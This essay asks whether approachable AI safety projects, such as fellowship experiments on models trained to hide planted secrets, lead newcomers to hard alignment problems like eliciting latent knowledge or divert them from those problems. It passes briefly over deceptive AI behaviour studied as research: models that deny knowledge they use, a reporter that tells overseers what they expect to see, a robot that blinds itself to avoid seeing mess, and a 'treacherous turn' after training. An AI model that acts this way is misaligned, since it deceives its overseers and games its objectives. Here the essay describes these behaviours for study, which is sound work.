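# Whether approachable AI safety projects lead researchers to the hard problems or keep them away

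## What the dispute is about

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want and keep doing it as they become more capable. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes security, monitoring and government policy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, describes the goal as training models to be helpful and honest, since powerful models that tried to manipulate or deceive people could do serious harm. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), thinks that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

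Most newcomers to AI safety begin with an approachable (or "tractable") project, which has a clear method and quick feedback and can be finished in months. Few begin with a hard problem, which has no agreed method and which its proponents think researchers must solve before anyone can trust AI much more capable than people. The dispute is about whether approachable projects lead people to the hard problems or occupy people who would otherwise work on them.

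### One worry, two projects

Two pieces of research worth comparing both start from the worry that a model may have information it does not give when asked.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted secrets in language models that anyone can download, training each model to use a fact while denying that it knew it. One model gave advice suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The team tried various methods of extracting the secret, passed each method's output to a second model, and counted how often the second model guessed correctly. Many of the methods beat simple baselines.

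The lead author did this work during MATS, the largest of the field's fellowships (funded programmes of a few months that pair newcomers with experienced mentors). The project suited a fellowship because the models were free and the core training set for the gender secret had 500 examples. Most importantly, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put it in the models themselves, so they could tell the same day if a method had failed and try another the next.

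In ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), researchers do not already know the answer. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the standard illustration, which involves a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts extremely well what the cameras will see over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay in the vault or someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to.

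The obvious approach is to add a component, the "reporter", that answers questions about the vault, and to reward it for correct answers. But nothing in this training favours an honest reporter, which passes on what the system has worked out, over one that works out what a person watching the screen would believe and says that instead. People can only mark answers in situations they understand, and in all of those situations both reporters get full marks. The two give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool the person watching, and then the person cannot mark the answers reliably.

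Proposed fixes have problems too. Trainers could penalise complicated reporters because they expect a reporter that imitates a human to be complicated. But if the system represents the vault as billions of particles, a reporter that picks out which of them make up the diamond could be even more complicated, and the penalty would then favour the one that imitates a human.

ARC rejects an algorithm if it can think of any plausible story in which the algorithm eventually breaks down. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ARC's contest announcement, describes the problem as "unsolved in the worst case", while granting that the worst case might never come up in practice. Someone can work on this problem for three months, think well the whole time, and finish with a list of ideas that do not work.

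The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, though. ARC ran a contest that was something like an approachable way into a hard problem. It offered $5,000 for any proposal that forced ARC to invent a new counterexample, and up to $50,000 for better ones. A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

### The usual way in

Researchers typically move from a student group or introductory course to a fellowship, then a first paper, then a job. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, met Buck Shlegeris of the safety non-profit Redwood Research at one of the society's retreats, did the MATS fellowship at Redwood and now works there. Others start organisations. Marius Hobbhahn paused a PhD to do MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

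Most people choose their first project during a fellowship, so the fellowship's form matters. In *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, the director of MATS recalled that it had grown from a pilot with five participants into a programme for 90 people, twice a year. Replying in 2023 to the charge that programmes like it were growing the field too fast, MATS reported that its median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan setting out the danger the project addressed, how the project would help, and what it would produce by which date. Some fellows then got a four-month extension, because two months is sometimes too short to tell who is promising. This doesn't rule out work on hard problems. MATS deliberately takes mentors with opposing views, and one of its alumni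 went on to lead a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most associated with foundational theory. Still, it must be much easier to write down outputs and deadlines for a planted-secret experiment than for ELK.

Much of the money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that her team there gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of capable people working on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact (which runs introductory courses), the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and university groups. Individuals can also get small grants. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund paid Hobbhahn to do safety research on the side in 2022. The employers at the end of the route are non-profits,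 the UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety teams of AI companies.

Bergal's team has some evidence about which steps matter. In 2023 it asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers, and a quarter of them put a university group among their top four influences. Bergal acknowledges that this figure probably overstates the programmes' influence, because the team found respondents partly through organisations it funds and the respondents knew who was asking.

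### The two claims

One side claims that approachable projects have a recruiting effect, meaning that they bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, train them, and send some of them on to hard problems. The other side claims that they have a diverting effect, meaning that the quick results, money and jobs they offer draw away people who would otherwise have worked on hard problems. Both effects can be real at once.

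The recruiting claim usually appears as career advice. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo tells people to look first for work with fast feedback, and warns junior researchers against "conceptual research" that never produces code or theorems. He adds that senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on work can perhaps step back and think about solutions at a high level. He also thinks the field's main shortage is mentors, which is another reason to learn on something a mentor can easily supervise. Bergal defends only the first half of the claim. She argues that programmes reliably move people into AI safety, but does not try to show that those people go on to foundational questions.

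On the other side, John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), accuses most of the field of streetlighting, or working where results are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. The word comes from the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), says the most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning that outsiders such as funders, employers and officials find work on them hard to understand and assess. The people who take them on therefore get less funding, less mentorship and fewer positions. The pseudonymous writer plex, in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), adds that AI companies find it easier to hire for work on present-day models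 and to judge the results, and that such work makes their products more useful.

### Which problems count as hard

There is no settled definition of "hard problem," so I suspect much of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on which researchers had moved to which problems.

People disagree about which AI safety problems count as hard, so a good part of the dispute would probably remain even if everyone agreed about which researchers had moved to which problems.

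In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that the hard part is working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything at all, which he considers more difficult than deciding what to aim it at. He saw almost nobody working on it. People who share this outlook often favour agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. This research is meant to apply to any advanced AI, however engineers build it.

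Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers have barely touched basic questions such as what values are. In the comments under his essay, he compares the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. In his analogy, most current alignment work is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability research is like learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations work is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. On this view, a researcher who leaves experiments for agent foundations has not necessarily reached the problems that matter.

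Others think the hard problems lie in real models. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, names two hard parts in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). One is overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers and whose answers nobody can check. The other is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well in situations nobody can inspect. He thinks researchers have so far met only easy versions of both, because people can still follow what current models do and see when something is wrong.

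Hubinger's list of what to work on includes mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. It also includes "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. The planted-secret project above is an approachable example of model organisms work, which Hubinger counts as leading towards the hard parts.

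Leopold Aschenbrenner made the opposite complaint to Wentworth's in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He thought the core difficulty was supervising superhuman systems, and objected that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to actual models. He also criticized most of the others, because he expected their techniques to fail on superhuman systems.

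These disagreements determine what counts as a loss. Ngo puts oversight, mechanistic interpretability and alignment theory in his top group, and lists Wentworth's research programme, on "natural abstractions", among the directions that newcomers overrate. If a student gave up natural abstractions for interpretability, Wentworth could fairly call that diversion, while Ngo would presumably call it good judgement. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Estimates of how many people work on the hard problems likewise depend on which problems are counted. plex estimates that somewhere in the mid tens of people worldwide work on what plex considers the main difficulties, but Hubinger's list would give a much larger number.

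The dispute rests on whether what researchers learn from today's models will hold for much more capable ones, which nobody can yet settle. plex argues that experiments stop being trustworthy once the system under study is smarter than the experimenter, because it could fake the data and because one failed experiment could leave no chance to run another. One commenter asked for evidence that current methods would fail to transfer, and another asked for evidence that they would succeed.

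### One career, described three ways

Lena, a hypothetical researcher, finishes a master's degree in computer science and spends six weeks on ELK without getting anywhere. She then joins a fellowship, where her mentor suggests an experiment with planted secrets. She has a paper within five months, and an AI company hires her to test its models for hidden behaviour. Three years later she is still there, supervising fellows of her own.

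Someone who believes in recruitment will point out that Lena was making no progress on ELK and had a job offer from a bank. The project kept her in the field and taught her how to run an experiment and when to drop one. She might return to ELK and would be much better at it than she was at 23.

Someone who believes approachable projects divert researchers from the hard problems will point to the six weeks. Lena had found a hard problem on her own, but her first encouraging mentor, first paper and first salary all came through other work, and each year she has more to lose by returning to that problem.

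Hubinger's list suggests another description, in which researchers who look for hidden behaviour in real models are already working on the hard parts and so don't need to return to them.

The first two descriptions differ on what Lena would have done without the fellowship and what she will do next. Evidence can help answer those questions, at least for large groups of people like her. The third differs on which jobs count as work on hard problems, and career data can't refute that. Anyone who measures where people go therefore has to say whose list of hard problems they are using.

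### A separate question

The dispute is about whether easier projects lead researchers to work on hard problems. This is easy to confuse with whether the projects help solve those problems. For example, would a technique that works on planted secrets also work on a secret nobody planted? The two questions can have different answers. A project might produce a tool that ELK researchers badly need, while everyone who built it never moves on to the hard problems. Or its results might be worthless, but its author might learn enough from the failure to do something important later.

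Wentworth separates two claims more carefully than his tone suggests. He says his account of how people end up on easy work would hold even if that work were the right work, and he argues elsewhere that it is the wrong work.

Even for someone who expects easier work to help, the question of whether it leads researchers to the hard problems or keeps them away remains open. Hubinger, for example, supports getting as far as possible on the easier parts and then using AI systems to do the research on the rest. But he also wants people working on the hard parts now, partly because researchers who have never worked on those problems would not know what to ask the AI systems for, or how to tell whether they were doing it well.

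## How to calculate the net effect

We can only guess what Lena would have done without her fellowship and whether she will ever go back to ELK. For a large group of people like her, we can guess what proportion would make each choice, and simple arithmetic then shows when approachable projects add people to the hard problems and when they take people away. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

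### The basic calculation

Suppose 50 people a year start on approachable projects. Each year, 5% of the people doing approachable work move to hard problems (the switching rate, s), and another 10% leave the field (the exit rate, x).

The group doing approachable work grows until as many people leave it each year as join it. If 50 people join and 15% leave each year, it levels off at 50/0.15, or about 333 people. Each year 5% of the group, about 17 people, move to hard problems, and 10% go elsewhere. The chance that an entrant ever switches to hard problems is s/(x + s), where s is the share who switch each year and x is the share who go elsewhere. Here that is 5/15, or one third.

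Seventeen researchers a year sounds like a success, but some of the 50 would have started on hard problems if nobody had offered them anything easier. Call their proportion the displacement share, d. If d is 10%, the hard problems lose five starters a year and gain 17 switchers. If d is 50%, they lose 25 and still gain only 17. Provided people stay equally long on hard problems however they arrive, approachable projects add to the hard-problem workforce when

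s/(x + s) > d

With these inputs, the net effect is zero when the displacement share is one third. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of entrants. Doubling the size of every programme would double the gain or loss but leave the threshold unchanged, as long as the new entrants resemble the old ones.

Only about 15 of the 17 switchers are recruits. With d at 10%, five of the 50 people would have worked on hard problems anyway, and if they switch at the same rate as everyone else, one or two of them still end up doing so. The other three or so have been diverted. The net effect is 15 recruits minus three diverted, or about 12 people a year, which is the same as 17 minus five. A programme that takes credit for every alumnus now working on a hard problem is overcounting, even if its net effect is good.

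### Changing one input at a time

The first adjustment is for how long people stay. Suppose switchers spend four years on hard problems while people who start there directly give up after two, perhaps because they run out of savings or ideas. Each switcher then counts for as much as two direct starters, and the break-even displacement share doubles to two thirds. If the stays are reversed, it falls to one sixth. Someone who thinks experience helps people persist can therefore accept that approachable projects displace many direct starters and still conclude that their net effect is positive.

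Raising the switching rate to 20% also moves the break-even to two thirds, because 20 of every 30 people who leave approachable work now go to hard problems. The group shrinks to 167 people but sends 33 a year onward instead of 17, and the average wait before a switch, 1/(x + s), falls from 6.7 years to 3.3. Keeping people in the field longer can produce the same break-even, but they take much longer to switch. If s stays at 5% and x drops from 10% to 2.5%, two thirds of entrants still switch eventually, after an average wait of more than 13 years. Low turnover therefore does little to get people onto hard problems soon, even though it looks good in a programme's statistics.

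Some people also move in the other direction. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* describes newcomers "flinching away" from hard problems towards easy ones. If 20% of people on hard problems leave the field each year anyway, and approachable work draws away another 10%, some of whom later return, the break-even falls from one third to one quarter.

That still leaves out researchers who never did an approachable project but can also be tempted away from the hard problems. If ten people a year start directly on hard problems whatever the programmes do, there would be 50 of them at any time without the temptation and about 38 with it. Counting that loss as well lowers the break-even to one fifth. Data on programme alumni alone would not show this loss.

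### How much time is left

A wait of 6.7 years may be trivial or fatal, depending on when AI much more capable than people arrives. Forecasters' estimates of that date differ by decades.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that without a deliberate slowdown a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human team. In the spring, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast a different milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming that it comes this century.

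With the original inputs, about two of every 50 people who start on approachable projects now will move to hard problems within a year. By 2050 about 16 will have moved, out of the 17 who ever will. So if only the next year counts, approachable projects must displace fewer than one entrant in 20 to break even. If the next 24 years count, the one-third figure is nearly right.

An option between these extremes is to treat later research as worth less than research now. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes a set of models, built for the non-profit Center for AI Safety, in which a year of research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed. The justification is that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who arrive early have more influence on a topic's direction. A loss of 20% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of about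 0.22, which is added to x and s in the denominator. This lowers the break-even in the basic example from 33% to about 13%. With the faster switching rate, the break-even falls from 67% to about 38%.

The same post notes that others take the opposite view, because the best safety work may need more advanced models and concepts than we have now. Someone who believes this shouldn't mind the wait much, and might even prefer that people spend it learning to run experiments.

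### What entrants would have done otherwise

The displacement share is the hardest input to estimate because it concerns something that did not happen. An obvious method is to ask people. MATS asked its fellows about their publications, and 78% of respondents said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Reporting on a later survey of 123 alumni, MATS (2026) warns that their accounts of what the programme did for them are subjective and that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

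A more basic problem is that people seem to be bad at answering this kind of question even when they are honest. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. The competition was run as an experiment with a control group, so he could check entrants' guesses about how they would have done with the opposite result. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them stay in business and grow. If fellows overrate their programmes in the same way, too many will say that they would never have reached the field without one, and estimates of d will be too low.

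Comparing fellows with similar people who were turned away would be better. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published such a comparison, although nearly all the material for it exists. The programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. Near the cut-off, the scores are a poor guide to who is better, so people just above and just below it should be similar except that some got in. She proposes using public records to find out where both groups are 18 months later. About 2,200 people applied to one recent MATS cohort for about 120 offers, so there are plenty of near-misses, but she thinks most programmes are too small to do this without pooling their data.

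Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to speed talented people into safety careers, and that being the sole reason anyone gets hired is secondary. This is a fair objection to a yes-or-no measure of displacement. If someone would have spent two years at a bank before starting on ELK, saving those two years is useful, but a yes-or-no measure would miss it. Another commenter, who works on a similar programme, said that it runs mostly for the sake of its three best participants, and a comparison at the cut-off reveals little about them. When someone else raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help.

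Her proposal needs one change to estimate d. She would record whether people work full-time on AI safety, which counts a job testing models for hidden behaviour the same as a job in agent foundations. Somebody would have to record which near-misses went on to hard problems, using a list of hard problems fixed in advance. Even then the estimate would probably be too low, because d is about what would happen without any approachable projects, and people whom one fellowship rejects often find another such project elsewhere.

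Economists have dealt with a very similar problem in American higher education. Two-year community colleges admit people who would not otherwise go to college, but they also attract people who would otherwise have gone straight to a four-year university. Cecilia Rouse called these effects "democratization" and "diversion" in *Democratization or diversion?* (1995). Mountjoy separated them in *Community Colleges and Upward Mobility* (2021), using linked school, college and earnings records from Texas. He compared students from similar neighbourhoods who lived equally far from a four-year college but at different distances from a two-year one, then compared students who lived equally far from a two-year college but at different distances from a four-year one. Of the students who enrolled because a two-year college was closer, about one third would otherwise have started at a four-year college,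 and the other two thirds would not have gone to college.

One third is a displacement share measured in a real population, but there is no reason to expect the same number in AI safety, where people choose among mentors around the world instead of between two nearby campuses. The method might still work. Some universities got an active safety group years before comparable ones did, and mentors on a given topic take fellows only in some years. These differences change which projects students can join without changing the students themselves. The samples would be small, and it would take several years to see where the students ended up.

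### Estimating the other two inputs

The switching rate is easier to estimate because it concerns things people actually did, which can be traced in publication records. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) labels each computer scientist every year as working in AI, systems or theory, according to where most of their papers fall, and counts a change of label as a move. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) groups each scientist's papers by shared references instead of using fixed labels, and treats each large cluster as a topic.

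Either method could produce a yearly rate for safety researchers once someone had decided which topics count as hard. But both depend on people publishing. A researcher who leaves interpretability for ELK and publishes nothing for three years will look like someone who quit, which makes s too low and x too high. Finding these researchers would require interviews or staff lists.

Chris Clay compiled more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. That would roughly match a leaving rate of x = 10% if the typical person in the data had finished a little over two years earlier. But Clay describes the result as preliminary, and it mixes people on approachable projects with people on hard ones, who may leave at different rates. Few measurements of career outcomes so far separate the two groups.

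### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts a mediocre researcher on a hard problem the same as an excellent one. The models built for the Center for AI Safety account for this difference. They estimate how many years of research a group would produce with a programme and without it, weight each year by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance, and subtract. By these estimates, one undergraduate summer course did poorly mostly because it barely changed the relevance of what its students later worked on. The post describes the inputs as "first-pass guesses", and Wentworth and Ngo would disagree about the relevance weights. Still, accounting for quality could easily reverse a result. If approachable projects divert ten weak candidates from the hard problems and lead five strong ones to them, the formula gives a net loss even though the field is better off.

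The formula also assumes that there is always room for one more person on hard problems. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if nobody equally good would have taken the job. Where posts or mentors are scarce, a switcher may take a place that someone else would have filled, and a displaced student may free one for somebody else. Approachable work can also compete with hard problems for money and reputation, which would shorten the time that people who never considered switching spend on hard problems. The rates can therefore change as programmes grow. They may also change over a career, since someone in their first year of approachable work is probably more willing to move than someone in their tenth.

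The largest omission is the value of approachable work in itself. In the basic example, two thirds of entrants never reach a hard problem, and the formula gives their careers no weight. Community colleges show how much this can matter. Mountjoy cites figures showing that only 33% of students who start at a two-year college in the United States transfer to a four-year one within six years. If we counted only four-year enrolment, we would set that 33% against his estimate that one third are diverted and conclude that the colleges achieve nothing, though the comparison is rough because the two figures describe different groups of students. Yet Mountjoy found that access to these colleges raised education and earnings overall, because the gains to people who would not otherwise have gone to college outweighed the losses to those diverted. For the same reason, a funder who thinks that testing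 today's models prevents real harm could accept a displacement share well above the break-even. Wentworth thinks most of that work is aimed at the wrong problems, so for him the number of people working on hard problems is close to the whole answer.

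## How approachable projects could lead people to hard problems

The calculation takes the switching rate as given. People might switch because well-defined problems bring in able machine learning researchers, because finishing a project teaches skills and shows who has them, because a bigger field can employ more theorists, or because an easier version of a problem is good practice for the hard one. Any of these could be true without the others, so a problem could attract a thousand people who never move on to a harder one.

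### Defining problems so that people will come

In 2016 many machine learning researchers did not want to discuss the long-term dangers of AI. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on these dangers, watched that summer's four White House symposia on AI and noticed that speakers often insisted on sticking to short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

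Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave these researchers something they could work on. They listed five problems "ready for experimentation today" and explained each with a robot that cleans an office:

- The robot might knock over a vase because its reward depends only on finishing the task.
- If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.
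- It can't ask somebody about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn from a few answers.
- It shouldn't find out by trial what a wet mop does to an electrical socket.
- Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

They also proposed experiments. One, for the problem of unfamiliar surroundings, was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then try to make its confidence match its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. A doctoral student could start on this within a week of reading about it.

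*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately left out superintelligence and contrasted its experiments with MIRI's "more philosophical" work. Dario Amodei explained this choice in a podcast interview (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). He had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI smarter than people, and found them thought-provoking. But he wanted researchers to stick for now to the kinds of system that already existed, and thought this would equip them to think about later ones. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and complained that most earlier discussion had been speculative.

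Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, was enthusiastic about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Within days of the paper's release, Karnofsky (2016) recommended it, in a post with the same title, to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the risks were and what research the organisation most wanted to fund. Four of the paper's six authors were already friends and technical advisers of the organisation.

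Researchers did take up the problems. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him, Amodei described how his team at OpenAI had asked people to compare pairs of short video clips. The team then trained a model to predict their choices, so the system had to ask only when it was unsure. He thought safety work should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning research, because that gives it a feedback loop. Paul Christiano, another of the six, later led a team that used human comparisons to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and AI companies now train their chatbots with versions of the method. Christiano then founded ARC and worked on ELK. He has worked on both kinds of problem, but the paper didn't bring him into the field, since he was writing about long-term risk before it came out.

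Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the Center for AI Safety, turned the idea into a strategy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave a second list of problems, and two of its authors had also worked on the 2016 list. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside then explained the thinking in a series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022). They argue that top researchers choose problems for interest more than for money. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, kept university posts when companies would have paid them to work full-time. They also argue that machine learning advances once a computer can score progress toward a goal, because human judgement is slow, expensive and noisy. They conclude that a good way to get more safety research is to find interesting subproblems, give them metrics and pay people to work on them. They think foundational research can't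 absorb many people.

If well-defined problems draw new people into AI safety, we would expect researchers to start work on such a problem soon after it is published, and many of them to have had no earlier interest in superintelligence. But this gives no reason to expect them to go on to a problem without a metric, such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Some recruits may not know there is a harder problem to go on to. Hendrycks later wrote that much of the academic audience for the 2021 list would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, so he put that discussion in the online series. He and Woodside also warn that research only indirectly connected to its original goal can drift away from it, especially when the people doing it don't share the goal. They want researchers and funders who do share it to keep checking for drift.

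Defining a problem so that researchers can work on it also means leaving some things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looks for difficulties that the definitions miss.

Some evidence also suggests that vague problems attract people fairly well. In the 2023 survey that Bergal describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 37 of the 329 respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among their top four influences. That writing ranges from essays on reasoning to warnings about superintelligence, and it doesn't offer projects that someone could finish in a term. Seven people named Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamps and six named MATS, which was new at the time. Because of how Bergal's team found its respondents, the survey would probably have missed an engineer who read *Concrete Problems* and started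 testing speech recognisers. The results are still evidence against the idea that a field needs a list of well-defined problems before anyone will join.

### Practising on an easier version

Recruits might also reach a hard problem without changing subject, if their work gets harder in the right way. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed projects of this kind in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably have given a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated the strangers. She saw getting its best advice, and knowing that it was the best, as a small version of supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors.

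One of her suggestions was an experiment called sandwiching. Expert programmers first train a model to write code, using their own examples and feedback. People who cannot program then try to train it to the same standard without the experts. They might have other models explain the code, or split the job among many people. The researchers can then compare the result with the experts' version to see how close the non-programmers got. As with the planted secrets, the researchers have an answer key, so they can finish the project. The non-programmers still face a real version of the difficulty, because the model knows more than they do.

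Cotra thought that some people would find this "meatier and more tractable" than conceptual research, and that funders and peers would find it easier to judge. A good software engineer could retrain for it in six to twelve months. She thought its greatest advantage might be room to grow, since it could take up a constant share, say 1% or 5%, of all machine learning work. But she did not claim that the people it attracted would later become theorists. She thought conceptual research needed a kind of inspiration or taste that few people have.

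MIRI's researchers commented on her draft and liked it more than she had expected. Yudkowsky said that if a proposal in this area looked as good as Christiano's work on summaries and Open Philanthropy did not fund it, he would write to other funders or even have MIRI pay. But he objected to the framing. He thought the problem was that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking, so he preferred research that found the medical knowledge inside it to research that adjusted its training from outside until the answers improved. He also estimated that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, and advised her to state the problem precisely and leave the method open.

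Hubinger, then at MIRI, worried that people would spend most of their time on engineering for one task, such as medical advice, and learn little about alignment. He preferred asking them to make GPT-3 truthful. Cotra replied that this would probably produce routine work on errors people could already notice, and Hubinger admitted he had not considered this. They disagreed about the slogan but had much the same worry, that newcomers would drift to the easiest work that fitted it. At least one newcomer later took up the proposal, a MATS fellow who wrote about it under Hubinger's supervision.

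The easier version also leaves out what many people fear most, that a model might behave well throughout training because it knows it is in training, and then cause harm once it is released. Cotra admitted that her projects did not target this "treacherous turn", but she guessed that small, visible cases would come before a full one, and that people with experience of large models would be able to find and study them. So far this guess looks fairly good, since Apollo and Hubinger's team at Anthropic now study deceptive behaviour in real models. It is still unsettled whether lessons from the small cases will hold for the full one.

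When a method works, Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list the conditions that might have made it work, for example that the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or that it had not altered its own surroundings. Learning to write that list prepares a newcomer for the hard problem. A newcomer who learns only that the method works may mistake the easy case for the general one and end up worse prepared than before.

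The forum post *Focus on the Hardest Part First* distinguishes two reasons for starting with an easier part of a problem. Suppose a plan needs solutions to A, B and C, and C looks nearly impossible. Working on A makes sense if the reason is that it will help with C. But if people work on A only to avoid C, and nobody ever solves C, their effort is wasted. Both kinds of work look the same to other people, and steady progress on A can make it hard for the researchers themselves to tell which kind they are doing.

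One commenter answered that solving easier versions builds the tools and intuition that C requires. Another described a childcare booking company that wants its calendar to be always available and accurate, even when the network fails. Computer scientists have proved that no system can guarantee both, so this commenter thought the company should accept a calendar that is occasionally wrong and work on its other problems. The post's author replied that a business can make money from part of a solution, but that an AI built with 90% of an alignment solution would still kill everyone. If the second commenter is right, someone who spends years on A and B might reasonably conclude that nobody needs to solve C.

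### Whether ability and skill carry over

Approachable projects also test researchers' ability. A mentor learns more about someone by watching them run three experiments than by reading their application form. If the same ability matters for hard problems, the field can look for its theorists among its best experimenters.

Hendrycks and Woodside examined whether early success predicts later success among machine learning researchers whose first lead-author paper at a leading conference appeared in 2015. They compared citations to these researchers' lead-author papers from 2016 and 2017 with citations to their papers from 2018 to 2020. The correlation was 0.55 on a logarithmic scale, so early success accounts for about 30% of the variation in later success. Part of that probably reflects advantage rather than ability, since early success brings better collaborators, more computing power and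 more readers, as they point out elsewhere in the series.

These researchers stayed in the same field, but the series also describes what happened when the field changed. Deep learning displaced most older methods in the 2010s. By Hendrycks and Woodside's account, most researchers switched to it, but most leaders in the older methods did not become leaders in deep learning. Skill in mathematics, optimisation and statistics had helped people succeed with the older methods, whereas deep learning favoured those who ran many experiments and trusted their hunches. Some computer vision professors stayed at the top because their earlier work had taught them similar skills.

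This is Hendrycks and Woodside's judgement, and they give no count. If it is right, experimenters should find it fairly easy to move to the hard parts on Hubinger's list, which involve real models. Moving to agent foundations would be the reverse of the move the professors made, which most of them did not manage well. The test also misses mediocre experimenters who would make good theorists.

Cotra describes the work in her projects as software and machine learning engineering, dealing with human contractors, and practical problem-solving, none of which is the taste she thought conceptual research needed. Judgement may carry over to conceptual research better than technique, since someone who has dropped several failing experiments has presumably learned something about when to drop an idea. But experimenters develop that judgement from much faster feedback than theorists get.

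Contacts probably carry over most easily. Neel Nanda, who now does research at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street and instead spent a year on three AI safety internships. He thinks the first, on theory, was of little use. The second was experimental work at DeepMind. He doesn't think that research was very important either, but it showed him that safety was a career with skills he could learn. He then went to Anthropic, where Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, became his mentor. Approachable work seems to have helped keep Nanda in AI safety, as the first half of the recruiting argument predicts. But he had tried theory first, and the approachable work led him further away from it.

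Training also takes time. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outperform top experts by 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people starting in the next year would permanently lag behind AI systems at research. Someone replied that people often start doing useful work less than a year after their first contact with the field. Even if so, most of that early work is presumably approachable, and they would still have to move on to something like ELK.

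### A bigger field and its theorists

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has almost doubled their impact. Bergal concludes that many people now taking jobs at places like Apollo, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams could do more good by starting, or joining early, organisations that bring others into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to advanced language models but argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruiting.

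Growth could help theorists even if few of the new people become theorists. If a field grows from 100 people to 1,000 while the share doing theory falls from 20% to 5%, the number of theorists still rises from 20 to 50. Cotra adds that a very small area is a bad place to work, because it has nobody to mentor beginners, nobody for experienced people to hire and no audience for results. Hendrycks and Woodside make a similar argument about the past. They doubt that anyone in the late 2000s could have developed safety techniques that would still be useful, but they argue that more safety researchers then would have meant more professors with their own students by 2022.

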